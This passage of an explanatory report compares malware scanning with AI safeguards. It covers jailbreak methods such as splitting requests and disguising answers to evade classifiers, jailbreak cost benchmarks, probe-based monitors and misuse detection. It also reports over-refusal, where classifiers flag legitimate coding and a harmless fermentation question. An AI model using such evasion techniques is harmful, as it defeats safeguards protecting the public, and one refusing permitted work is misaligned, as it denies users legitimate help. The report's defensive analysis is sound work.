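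Signature updates also help attackers, because a vendor has to send them to all its customers, some of whom may be malware authors. An author can rescan the malware after each update and prepare a replacement as soon as the scanner recognises it. *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns* (Christodorescu and Jha) describes detection as a game in which malware writers disguise code and researchers try to undo the disguise. Private testing lets malware writers see how defenders have responded before they release new code.

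Vendors can reduce this advantage by running some of the analysis on their own servers. When Zhu and colleagues tested 36 desktop scanners, they disconnected the computers from the internet to stop the products from uploading files or reporting results. A malware author can do the same, but then can't find out whether the malware would pass the vendor's online checks.

*Trident* (2026) reports that malware developers often submit early versions of their work to public detection tools. One such tool, VirusTotal, lets approved users see and download newly submitted files, so a developer who tests there may give defenders a sample before the attack begins.

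### How learned detectors age

*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) attributes the widespread adoption of machine learning in malware detection to this contest between attackers and defenders. A learned detector is a classifier trained on examples of harmless and malicious files. It looks for combinations of features, such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it uses. It can recognise malware that nobody has analysed, provided it resembles known malware. The detector tends to become less accurate over time because both malware and ordinary software change. Researchers call these changes concept drift.

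*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that common testing methods had hidden much of this problem. Researchers often mixed apps from different years, then trained a detector on some and tested it on the rest. The detector could therefore learn from a 2016 app before being tested on a related app from 2014, which is impossible in real use.

To measure the effect, Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 per cent of them malicious. They tested two detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, and rated them by F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. When the detectors were trained and tested on apps from all the years mixed together, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the team trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them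 on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

Retraining recovers much of the lost accuracy, but someone has to label new examples as harmless or malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues labelled the 1 per cent of each month's apps that the detector was least certain about, or 709 apps over two years. This raised DREBIN's score to 0.71 and MaMaDroid's to 0.46. Labelling 10 per cent raised them to 0.80 and 0.66, almost as high as the 0.82 and 0.68 from labelling all 71,988 apps.

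Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 items a day by hand. At that rate, labelling the 709 apps would take about nine days, and the full set about two and a half years. Ageing is therefore largely a maintenance problem, and choosing the sample well reduces the work. But neither detector regained the score it had achieved with the years mixed together, and an extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that performance may remain inconsistent even with retraining. Researchers are still looking for ways to keep detectors up to date with less work. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes one method, which reuses a mixture of typical and unusual older samples during retraining.

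Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, studied ageing over a longer period, with more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained four types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and did not update them. The one that did best on apps from those same years, LightGBM, had these average results:

| Years of the apps tested | F1 score | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
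|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2013–2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The detector missed far more malware over time but did not raise more false alarms. Users would therefore have had little reason to complain, and the vendor could have overlooked the decline unless it kept testing the detector on new malware.

Accuracy dropped sharply in 2017, was better from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again in 2024. The same type of detector deteriorated less on another collection of Android apps, where the share of malware it missed rose from 22 to about 45 per cent. These results show how quickly old training data loses its value. They don't measure how much malware current products miss, because commercial vendors update their detectors.

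A malware detector may lose little accuracy over a few months. Joyce and colleagues trained one on a year of files and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. It caught 94 per cent of the malware with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. They also tested it on two harder groups, new malware families and the 6,315 files that every scanner had initially missed, each mixed with the same 303,000 harmless files. On a measure of how well the detector separates malware from harmless files, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.90 for the new families but only 0.57 for the initially missed files. Malware that evades existing scanners therefore seems harder to detect than malware that is merely new. One possible reason is that the detector's training labels came from the scanners' own verdicts.

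Filters on AI models are learned classifiers too, so their developers should expect to need new training examples as users and attackers change what they write.

### What signatures still do well

Antivirus products still use signatures to stop known malware because checking a file against a list takes little computing power and does not require the scanner to predict what a program will do. A well-chosen signature causes few false alarms and usually identifies the malware, which helps people remove it. Known families also remain a large part of the problem. Twelve of them accounted for 34 per cent of the malicious files in the main collection that Joyce and colleagues assembled.

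One signature can protect every customer, and a signature taken from code that many versions share can stop all of them. This protection lasts. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, at least one scanner flagged 7,197 files on the first day, and at least two scanners flagged 97 per cent of those files throughout the following year. Attackers cannot use the same file for long without losing many potential victims, so they have to keep producing and testing new versions. Packers and automated testing have made this easy for well-equipped criminals, but scanners are still likely to detect old malware that other people merely reuse.

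## Filters on what people ask AI models and what the models answer

A list of forbidden prompts, the closest equivalent of a list of malware signatures, would be nearly useless, because people can phrase the same request in countless ways. AI developers therefore train classifiers to sort text by its meaning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced filters called Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. They are named after a "constitution", a set of written rules on what content is permitted and forbidden, which Anthropic uses to generate artificial conversations for training. The filters described here cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

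In the first versions, one classifier read the prompt and another read the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could break up a request so that the prompt classifier did not recognise it. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that the answer made sense only alongside the prompt, which the answer classifier never received. Both attacks resemble the recoded and assembled texts that Glukhov and colleagues had described in theory.

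### A cheap check, then a stronger one

Anthropic's first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together. It checks the prompt first, then keeps checking as the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway through. It also cost about 50 per cent more to run than the two separate classifiers. To bring the cost down, the team put a much cheaper check in front of it. The resulting system works as follows:

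1. As the model reads and writes, it computes activations for each token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe, which is a very simple classifier, turns these activations into a score for how likely the conversation is to be harmful.
2. The system averages the scores over recent tokens, so that one odd word does not set off an alarm.
3. If the average stays below a threshold, the user receives the answer as normal. This happens with about 94.5 per cent of traffic.
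4. If the average passes the threshold, a stronger classifier, adapted from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the whole exchange.
5. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 55 per cent and the classifier 45 per cent, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

The probe's calculation is a single line:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

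Training the probe is harder than running it. Each training conversation has one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token, and a harmful conversation may start innocently. A simple training method would teach the probe to score innocent openings as harmful. The team instead gave most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, which lets the probe score an opening as harmless until the conversation turns harmful.

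The two stages also tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the scores of outside classifiers agreed more closely with each other than with the probe's scores. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

### Anthropic's test results

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer most harmful requests in a given field. Testers concentrate on these because carrying out a harmful process takes many exchanges with a model, so a single lucky answer is of limited use. Xander Davies gives this explanation in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

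The testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
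|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production system costs less than 4 per cent as much to run as the previous generation and refuses 0.05 per cent of requests. The first published version, in early 2025, refused 0.38 per cent of requests and added 23 per cent to the cost of running the model.

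There is weaker evidence that the new system is harder to break. Testers made 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but about 12 per cent of the time they would have found one or none by chance. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

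No tester in the bounty programme found a way to get all eight answers from the production system. Four methods had done so against the previous generation, after an average of 27 hours' work. One had done so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The two-stage version without a probe also withstood the programme, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside it did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The absence of a successful attack in a bounty programme may therefore depend as much on who took part as on how strong the filter is.

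Outside observers have been similarly cautious about the production system's result. The think tank CNAS (2026) calls it progress but points out that testers still found non-universal jailbreaks. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic's paper, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### A fortyfold rise in effort

UK AISI has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, and the jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But jailbreaking had come to take more work. One model took an expert 10 minutes to break with a publicly known method. Another, released six months later, took more than 7 hours, about 40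 times as long, and required a new method.

Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended fields, and two models are too few to establish a trend. UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems. Even within one model, getting requests about other kinds of harm past the safeguards often took far less time, because some filters cover only one field.

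In data from a public competition, more capable models were not much harder to break, and capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. UK AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort developers put into building and testing their defences. If so, safeguards will not improve automatically as models do, and a developer that puts little effort into them will fall behind.

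### What it costs to break four models

Until 2026, developers mostly described their safeguards in their own terms, which made the safeguards hard to compare. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against leading models from four companies. It started with 67 jailbreak components, most adapted from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. It tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced tester had put together.

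The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half asked for dangerous technical details without stating a motive, and half were openly malicious. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested them in three rounds. To count as a universal jailbreak, a combination had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests in a field, then on at least half of another 24, and finally on at least 75 per cent of all 72.

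| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

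The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's launch article, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which also puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards alone at $24. These are estimates for someone who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 6 per cent of the random combinations worked on Grok, compared with 77 per cent of the expert ones. The true success rates are probably higher. The team compared its automated grading with human judgements of 600 responses and found that the grading had counted 2.3 per cent of failures as successes but had missed 23.6 per cent of successes.

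The zeros for Claude and GPT show that someone who tries known components at random will probably waste a lot of money, but they don't show that the models have no weaknesses. If three in every thousand random combinations worked on a model, a sample of 1,000 would still contain no successes about 5 per cent of the time. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that rate would mean over 300,000 working jailbreaks.

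Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which use a model's responses to improve the next attempt. They describe such attacks as particularly effective against the best-defended models but too expensive to run on such a large scale. The leaderboard therefore sets a minimum standard, which is easier to meet than resisting an adaptive attacker.

Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports that, according to OpenAI's safety documentation, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks that UK AISI reported. FAR.AI found no such jailbreaks, but it tested the released model later and used fixed attacks, so its result does not contradict UK AISI's.

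Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used automated adaptive attacks on two Anthropic models. The strongest method succeeded on 11.5 per cent of the harmful aims tested against Claude Opus 4.8, and no method exceeded 6.1 per cent against Fable 5. The attacks still produced 1,620 harmful answers from Opus and 702 from Fable. They needed no human expert and usually succeeded after one or two refinements.

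All four companies have continued to update their models, and newer measurements use different methods. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models and estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, its estimates for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7 per cent for chemical weapons and 6.2 per cent for biological ones. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4 per cent for chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have about a 69 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer about chemical weapons from Gemini, and about a 25 per cent chance from GPT. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also counts how often models answer harmless requests, so a model can't get a high score by refusing everything.

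### Recognising new attacks

Like malware signatures, some AI safeguards fail when attackers vary a known method. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of the best-known ones. Many of the adapted versions worked against Grok and Gemini.

Claude and GPT resisted the same reworked versions, so filters and safety training can work against attacks that differ from the known examples. There is some further evidence from 0DIN, which keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks and found that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7 but only 11 on Fable 5. The count for Fable is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to the model before 0DIN finished testing. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards result from more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, which suggests that other developers could reach the same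 level but would need time.

AI filters may have an advantage over malware scanners. A packed program does everything the original did, but a model may answer less accurately when a request is disguised, so an attacker who gets past the filter may receive a bad answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but 49 and 32.3 per cent when they used two jailbreak methods. Developers shouldn't depend on this effect, because later research at Anthropic found almost no loss of accuracy in newer models.

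Timm and colleagues say that probes can also be harder to get past than filters that read only text, because a probe uses the activations that the model produces while interpreting a disguised prompt. Similarly, an antivirus product can wait for a packed program to unpack itself. But a probe depends on the model it protects, and in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, warns that defences built on the same activations may fail together.

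### Attacking a service that can respond

Malware authors could test in private, but people looking for a jailbreak in a hosted model give the developer a chance to respond. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that jailbreaks of the best models are becoming like zero-days, software flaws that attackers exploit before the maker knows about them. An attacker can use a jailbreak unnoticed for a while, but heavy use is likely to reveal it, and the developer can then retrain a filter quickly and cheaply.

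The US Commerce Department placed controls on Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026 over a reported jailbreak, according to the security company F5. Anthropic suspended access but objected that the jailbreak was narrow and involved a type of weakness found in every deployed model. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of Anthropic's tests but also flagged some legitimate coding requests.

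Closing accounts has worked less well. Gleave says Anthropic blocks accounts from China, but everyone he knows there has an account. Users can cheaply replace a closed account through resellers, and some legitimate resellers of model access do not tell the developer which customer sent a request. Gleave would like developers to require a minimum deposit, which would make repeated bans expensive for users without forcing them to prove their identity.

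Attackers can also develop a jailbreak privately on a downloadable model and then try it on a hosted one. Gleave says this works less well than it did a few years ago, because companies train their models in increasingly different ways.

### The price of one success

A malware author with an automated tool can find a version that gets past a scanner with almost no effort. Jailbreaking the best-defended AI models takes much more. UK AISI's expert needed over 7 hours in one case, and Gleave says his team usually needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the strongest models. But $58 was enough to jailbreak the weakest of the four models that FAR.AI tested.

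Once someone finds a jailbreak, other people can use it without repeating the search. If an expert spends 80 hours finding one and 100 people use it before the developer notices, that is less than an hour of expert work per person. How long a jailbreak works before the developer blocks it therefore matters as much as how long it takes to find.

Attackers can also switch models. A group that cannot get help from Claude may try Grok, so a strong filter on one model protects the public less if a similarly capable model's filter is easy to bypass. A good antivirus scanner, by contrast, protected its users whatever other people installed.

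### Gleave's change of mind

Gleave worked for a decade on attacks against machine learning and expected attackers to keep winning. He now thinks the contest is "defense dominant with the right technologies", at least when the attacker wants detailed help over a long conversation. His earlier pessimism came partly from image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. That attack needs only one mistake, whereas someone who wants help with a weapon needs a model to understand the aim and keep giving useful answers for thousands of words, and any of several separate defences could block the exchange.

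He also points to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Testers can often get such a model to comply, but they struggle to keep the harmful purpose out of those steps, where another filter can detect it. If he could keep only one defence, he would keep monitoring the conversation and the reasoning.

Franco concludes that even the best models of the same generation remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". Williams-King and colleagues had predicted this because new attacks take fewer resources to develop than new defences. Franco and Gleave disagree partly because Franco counts individual harmful answers as breaks, while Gleave is talking about sustained help with a whole project. A model that produces harmful answers for 6 per cent of harmful aims is clearly breakable, but may still be a poor assistant for someone who needs dozens of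 consecutive answers.

That defence is weaker if an attacker needs only one answer. Gleave concedes that a targeted jailbreak could supply the one step an attacker is missing, and that testers may pay too much attention to universal jailbreaks. UK AISI's results for GPT-5.6 also weaken his argument, because those jailbreaks were universal, supported long cyber tasks and in some cases took hours rather than weeks. The testers were experts, though, and Gleave accepts that the current defences would probably not stop a government or a rich criminal group.

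The evidence so far supports a limited version of his optimism. The best safeguards have become much harder to defeat, probably hard enough to put off many people with little skill or patience. They still do not reliably stop experts, and two of the four companies that FAR.AI tested had weaker safeguards than the best.

Gleave is less hopeful about requests with both good and bad uses. A developer can refuse most detailed questions about dangerous pathogens and inconvenience relatively few people, although some harmless questions are caught too. Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented and was switched to another model because the question involved biology. Refusing so broadly is impractical for software, because code that hides malware in a computer can closely resemble code for an ordinary hardware driver. Anthropic has published a list of which cyber harms Fable 5's classifiers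 are designed to prevent and which they are not. Which harms to include is a policy decision that people would still have to make if the classifiers were more accurate.

### From attacker effort to estimated risk

To judge whether a model is safe to release, a developer needs to know more than that a jailbreak takes 7 hours or costs $14,000. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to link such figures to that judgement. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system stays below a stated limit. Theirs concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

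The developer begins by measuring effort:

1. Experts write a set of requests that a novice would need to make along a particular route to harm.
2. Testers try to get answers to them from the protected model, and the developer records how many each tester has obtained after each hour of work.
3. The developer does not actually close the testers' accounts, because that would interrupt the search. It adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received, based on how long a separate team needs to get a new account.
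4. The developer combines the results into a curve, E(r), the total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests.

Next, the developer estimates how the extra time would change the number of successful attacks. Let a be the expected number of attempts a year, D the damage from each success, f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to persist, and p(t) the probability that someone who persists for time t succeeds. The expected yearly damage is

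R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R for a world with the protected model and for a world without it. The difference is the model's uplift, the risk that it adds. Safeguards enter the calculation by delaying progress. If an attacker could make Q requests a day to an unprotected model, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

An attacker reaches the same chance of success with the protected model as with an unprotected one, but only after spending additional time E(r) getting past the safeguards.

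An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a project needs 60 answers, and a novice with an unprotected model gets two a day. After 30 days, the novice has a 10 per cent chance of success, which does not change with further work. If the safeguards add 90 days, reaching that point takes 120 days. Suppose also that 20 people a year make an attempt, of whom 30 per cent would persist for 30 days but only 2 per cent for 120:

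- With the unprotected model, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.6 a year.
- With the protected model, it is 20 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.04 a year.
- If there would be 0.01 successes a year without the model, the uplift is 0.59 for the unprotected version and 0.03 for the protected one.

Anyone patient enough can break the safeguards in this example, yet they remove about 95 per cent of the added risk, mostly because people give up. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how persistent dangerous people are, which is much harder to measure than how long a jailbreak takes.

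It also depends on the jailbreak remaining hard to find. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the 90 days could shrink to almost nothing and the uplift would return to 0.59. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue after release, including searches of social media and criminal markets for new jailbreaks. Their hypothetical developer promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month, restricting access to the model if necessary. In one simulation, the risk took three months to pass the limit after all the safeguards failed, because novices still needed time to complete their projects. A month was soon enough in that case, but the simulation used example values, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary.

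They describe their calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. For example, the calculation treats attempts as independent and assumes that an AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. A developer can compensate by choosing cautious values for the parameters, but overly cautious values would produce constant warnings about models that are safe enough.

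Another difficulty is that the calculation measures a model's uplift against a world without that model, where people can still get help elsewhere. If a competitor's model is easy to break, releasing another weakly protected model may appear to add little risk. Several developers could each make that argument and leave the public exposed to a risk that none of them counts as its own.

The method works best against slow projects, because they give the developer time to notice a new jailbreak and respond. Clymer and colleagues do not have a solution for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, which may include some cyberattacks.

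## Behaviour monitoring and the cost of false alarms

Behaviour monitoring looks for harm in what a program or user does, which is harder to disguise than the contents of a file or a prompt. Ransomware has to encrypt files, and someone who runs a fraud with an AI model has to keep using the model. The main weakness of monitoring is that harmful behaviour often consists of ordinary actions, so monitors raise many false alarms that people have to sort through.

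### From the sandbox to the whole organisation

Antivirus companies used behaviour monitoring in their laboratories before selling it to customers. Their analysts ran suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated and usually simulated computer where a program can do no lasting damage. A sandbox records which files the program changes, which other programs it starts and which internet addresses it contacts. Scanners also simulated programs briefly, but mainly to unpack them and search for a signature. Many organisations later put sandboxes at the entrance to their networks to test email attachments before delivering them.

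A sandbox usually observes a program for only a few minutes. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which became common in the 2010s, observe every computer in an organisation for as long as it is switched on. They work roughly as follows:

1. A sensor on each computer records events, such as a program starting, a file changing or a user logging in.
2. The sensor sends these records to a central server.
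3. Software on the server compares them with known patterns of attack and with the computer's usual activity, and raises an alert if something looks wrong.
4. An analyst in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches over an organisation's systems, decides whether the alert is real.
5. If it is, the analyst can stop the program, disconnect the computer and search the stored records for the start of the attack.

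The records are useful even if nothing raised an alert at the time, because analysts can search them again once they know what to look for.

Monitoring users is an older idea than EDR. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) dates the field to about 1980 and describes two methods. Signature detection looks for behaviour already listed as undesirable. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a particular user or computer, so it can catch new kinds of attack and employees who abuse their legitimate privileges. However, a patient attacker may gradually train the system to treat harmful activity as normal.

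### Malware that waits and attackers who log in

WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker*, an article from the security company ESET, reports that malware developers routinely try to hide their programs' true behaviour from inspection. One Russia-aligned group, for example, has checked whether common analysis tools were running. A program can also stay inactive until the sandbox run ends. Analysts can extend the run, but this soon becomes expensive. Kaspersky detects 500,000 malicious files a day. Running that many files for five minutes each would take about 1,700 sandboxes working around the clock, and running them for an hour each would take about 21,000.

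Malware must eventually do something harmful to be useful to its author, so it cannot outwait a monitor that stays on the victim's computer. Some attackers therefore attack the monitor itself. ESET has documented many "EDR killers", tools that attack security products directly. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a Chinese-speaking group that used the company's Claude models to study a major intrusion-detection product and found several previously unknown flaws in it.

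An EDR sensor is exposed to such attacks because it runs on the computer the intruder wants to control. Developers of hosted AI models have an advantage because their monitors run on their own servers, where users cannot tamper with them.

Other attackers need little or no malware because they use tools already present on the victim's systems, which security practitioners call "living off the land". An intruder with an administrator's password can copy files, create accounts and control other computers with programs the administrator uses every day. The monitor records every action, but each one may look like normal work. A stricter rule would catch more intruders but also interrupt more administrators.

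### More alerts than analysts can check

In a survey reported in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), 20 people who work in security operations centres (SOCs) confirmed that their tools produced many false positives, which staff had to check by hand. A more detailed study of 21 practitioners traced most of these to benign triggers, which are alerts that correctly report a suspicious event with an innocent explanation, such as a company's own security test. The vendor cannot fix these alerts as it would fix a bug, because the product is working as intended and only someone who knows the organisation can tell that the event was harmless.

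Those figures reflect the opinions of a small number of people. Yang, Chen and colleagues sought firmer evidence in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* by analysing the network alerts of a working SOC. As the title suggests, an accurate alert may not need a response, because many attacks fail. The paper also cites a 2021 survey of 2,303 security staff, in which 51 per cent felt the volume of alerts overwhelmed their team and 55 per cent were not entirely confident in their ability to prioritise and respond.

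Analysts also make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), a field study in which 12 SOC staff sorted alarms, 83 per cent of their decisions were correct. If analysts were equally accurate with real and false alarms, and 10 in every 1,000 alarms were real, they would recognise about 8 of the 10 but also treat about 168 false alarms as real. A human check therefore reduces false alarms but does not eliminate them, and it misses some real attacks.

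Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. The same paper cites a 2019 study in which Kokulu and colleagues argued that false positives had no significant effect on the SOCs they examined. Experienced analysts may be able to dismiss familiar false alarms quickly, but an attacker can exploit that habit. Axelsson repeats advice published in 1948 that an intruder should try to get past burglar alarms during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

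### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

The scanner that checked 1,010 files raised mostly false alarms because few of the files were malicious. Axelsson showed that the problem is much worse when attacks are rarer. He began with a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In a population of a million, the test correctly identifies 99 of the 100 sick people but also gives a positive result for 9,999 healthy ones, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they overlook how rare the disease is and so expect most positive results to be correct.

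The same calculation works for any detector. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

precision = rT / (rT + (1 − r)F)

Here r is the base rate, T is the detection rate, and F is the false positive rate. The numerator counts true alarms, and the denominator counts all alarms.

Axelsson applied this to a small office network that generates a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting 10 records, which gives a base rate of 20 in a million. The results were as follows:

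| Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.001% | 67% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 58% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 2% |

Cutting the detection rate by almost a third lowers precision only slightly, but raising the false positive rate a hundredfold makes the alarm nearly useless. Axelsson therefore called the false positive rate the limiting factor. Research he reviewed on operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

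He expected the problem to persist because faster computers would produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions. But his assumptions fit some monitors better than others. He acknowledged that an anomaly detector might look for a stolen identity, which could affect far more than 10 records.

### One harmful exchange in a million

AI developers face the same arithmetic on a larger scale. Suppose a model handles 100 million exchanges a day and one in a million is harmful. That rate is an assumption, because developers can count only the misuse they find. Suppose also that a monitor detects 95 per cent of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of harmless ones, roughly the share of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's production filter refused. Each day, the monitor would flag about 95 harmful exchanges and 50,000 harmless ones.

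The monitor correctly flags 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges. It also flags about 50,000 harmless ones, so its precision is

95 / (95 + 50,000) ≈ 0.19%

If each flag took five minutes to review, the developer would need more than 500 reviewers working eight hours a day, who would see one harmful exchange for every 526 harmless ones. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would increase precision only to 0.20 per cent, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would increase it to 1.9 per cent. The assumed base rate matters even more. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, the original monitor's precision would be 16 per cent.

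Whether such low precision is acceptable depends on what the developer does with a flag. Refusing 50,000 exchanges out of 100 million inconveniences a small share of users, most of whom can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. But closing an account for every flag would be unacceptable, because almost all the people affected would be innocent.

### Adding up evidence by account

Precision improves greatly if the developer considers all of an account's exchanges together. Suppose the same 100 million exchanges come from a million accounts with 100 each, and the 100 harmful ones come from just 10 accounts. The developer flags an account only after the monitor has flagged a certain number of its exchanges. If the monitor's errors are independent, the results are:

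| Flagged exchanges required | Innocent accounts flagged | Harmful accounts flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 48,782 | 10 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 1,198 | 10 | 0.8% |
| 3 | About 20 | 10 | 34% |
| 4 | Fewer than 1 | 10 | 98% |

An innocent account has about a 5 per cent chance of receiving at least one false flag, but only about a one in four million chance of receiving four. A harmful account in this example makes 10 harmful requests and is almost certain to reach four flags. The monitor is no more accurate than before, but the developer is now using it to judge whole accounts instead of single requests, which is easier.

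In practice, the same innocent people tend to set off the monitor repeatedly, so its errors are not independent. Suppose 1,000 of the accounts belong to virologists and security researchers, and the monitor wrongly flags 5 per cent of their exchanges. About 740 would receive at least four flags, and precision would fall from 98 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Pooling evidence helps most with random errors and least with people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. To assess those people, the developer needs other information, such as who employs them.

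Attackers can also spread their requests over many accounts. If each of the 100 harmful exchanges came from a different account, hardly any of those accounts would reach four flags. Harm may also occur while the defender waits for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma for ordinary computer networks, where acting on every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, which set rules for when to respond. These policies suit a fraud that lasts for months better than a request for a single dangerous fact.

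### How AI companies find misuse

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. It found them through automated safeguards and staff investigations. Its September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes how the two work together.

In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application, along with every related exchange. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic investigated further, partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found that the request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Blocking the exchanges would not have revealed the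 platform on its own.

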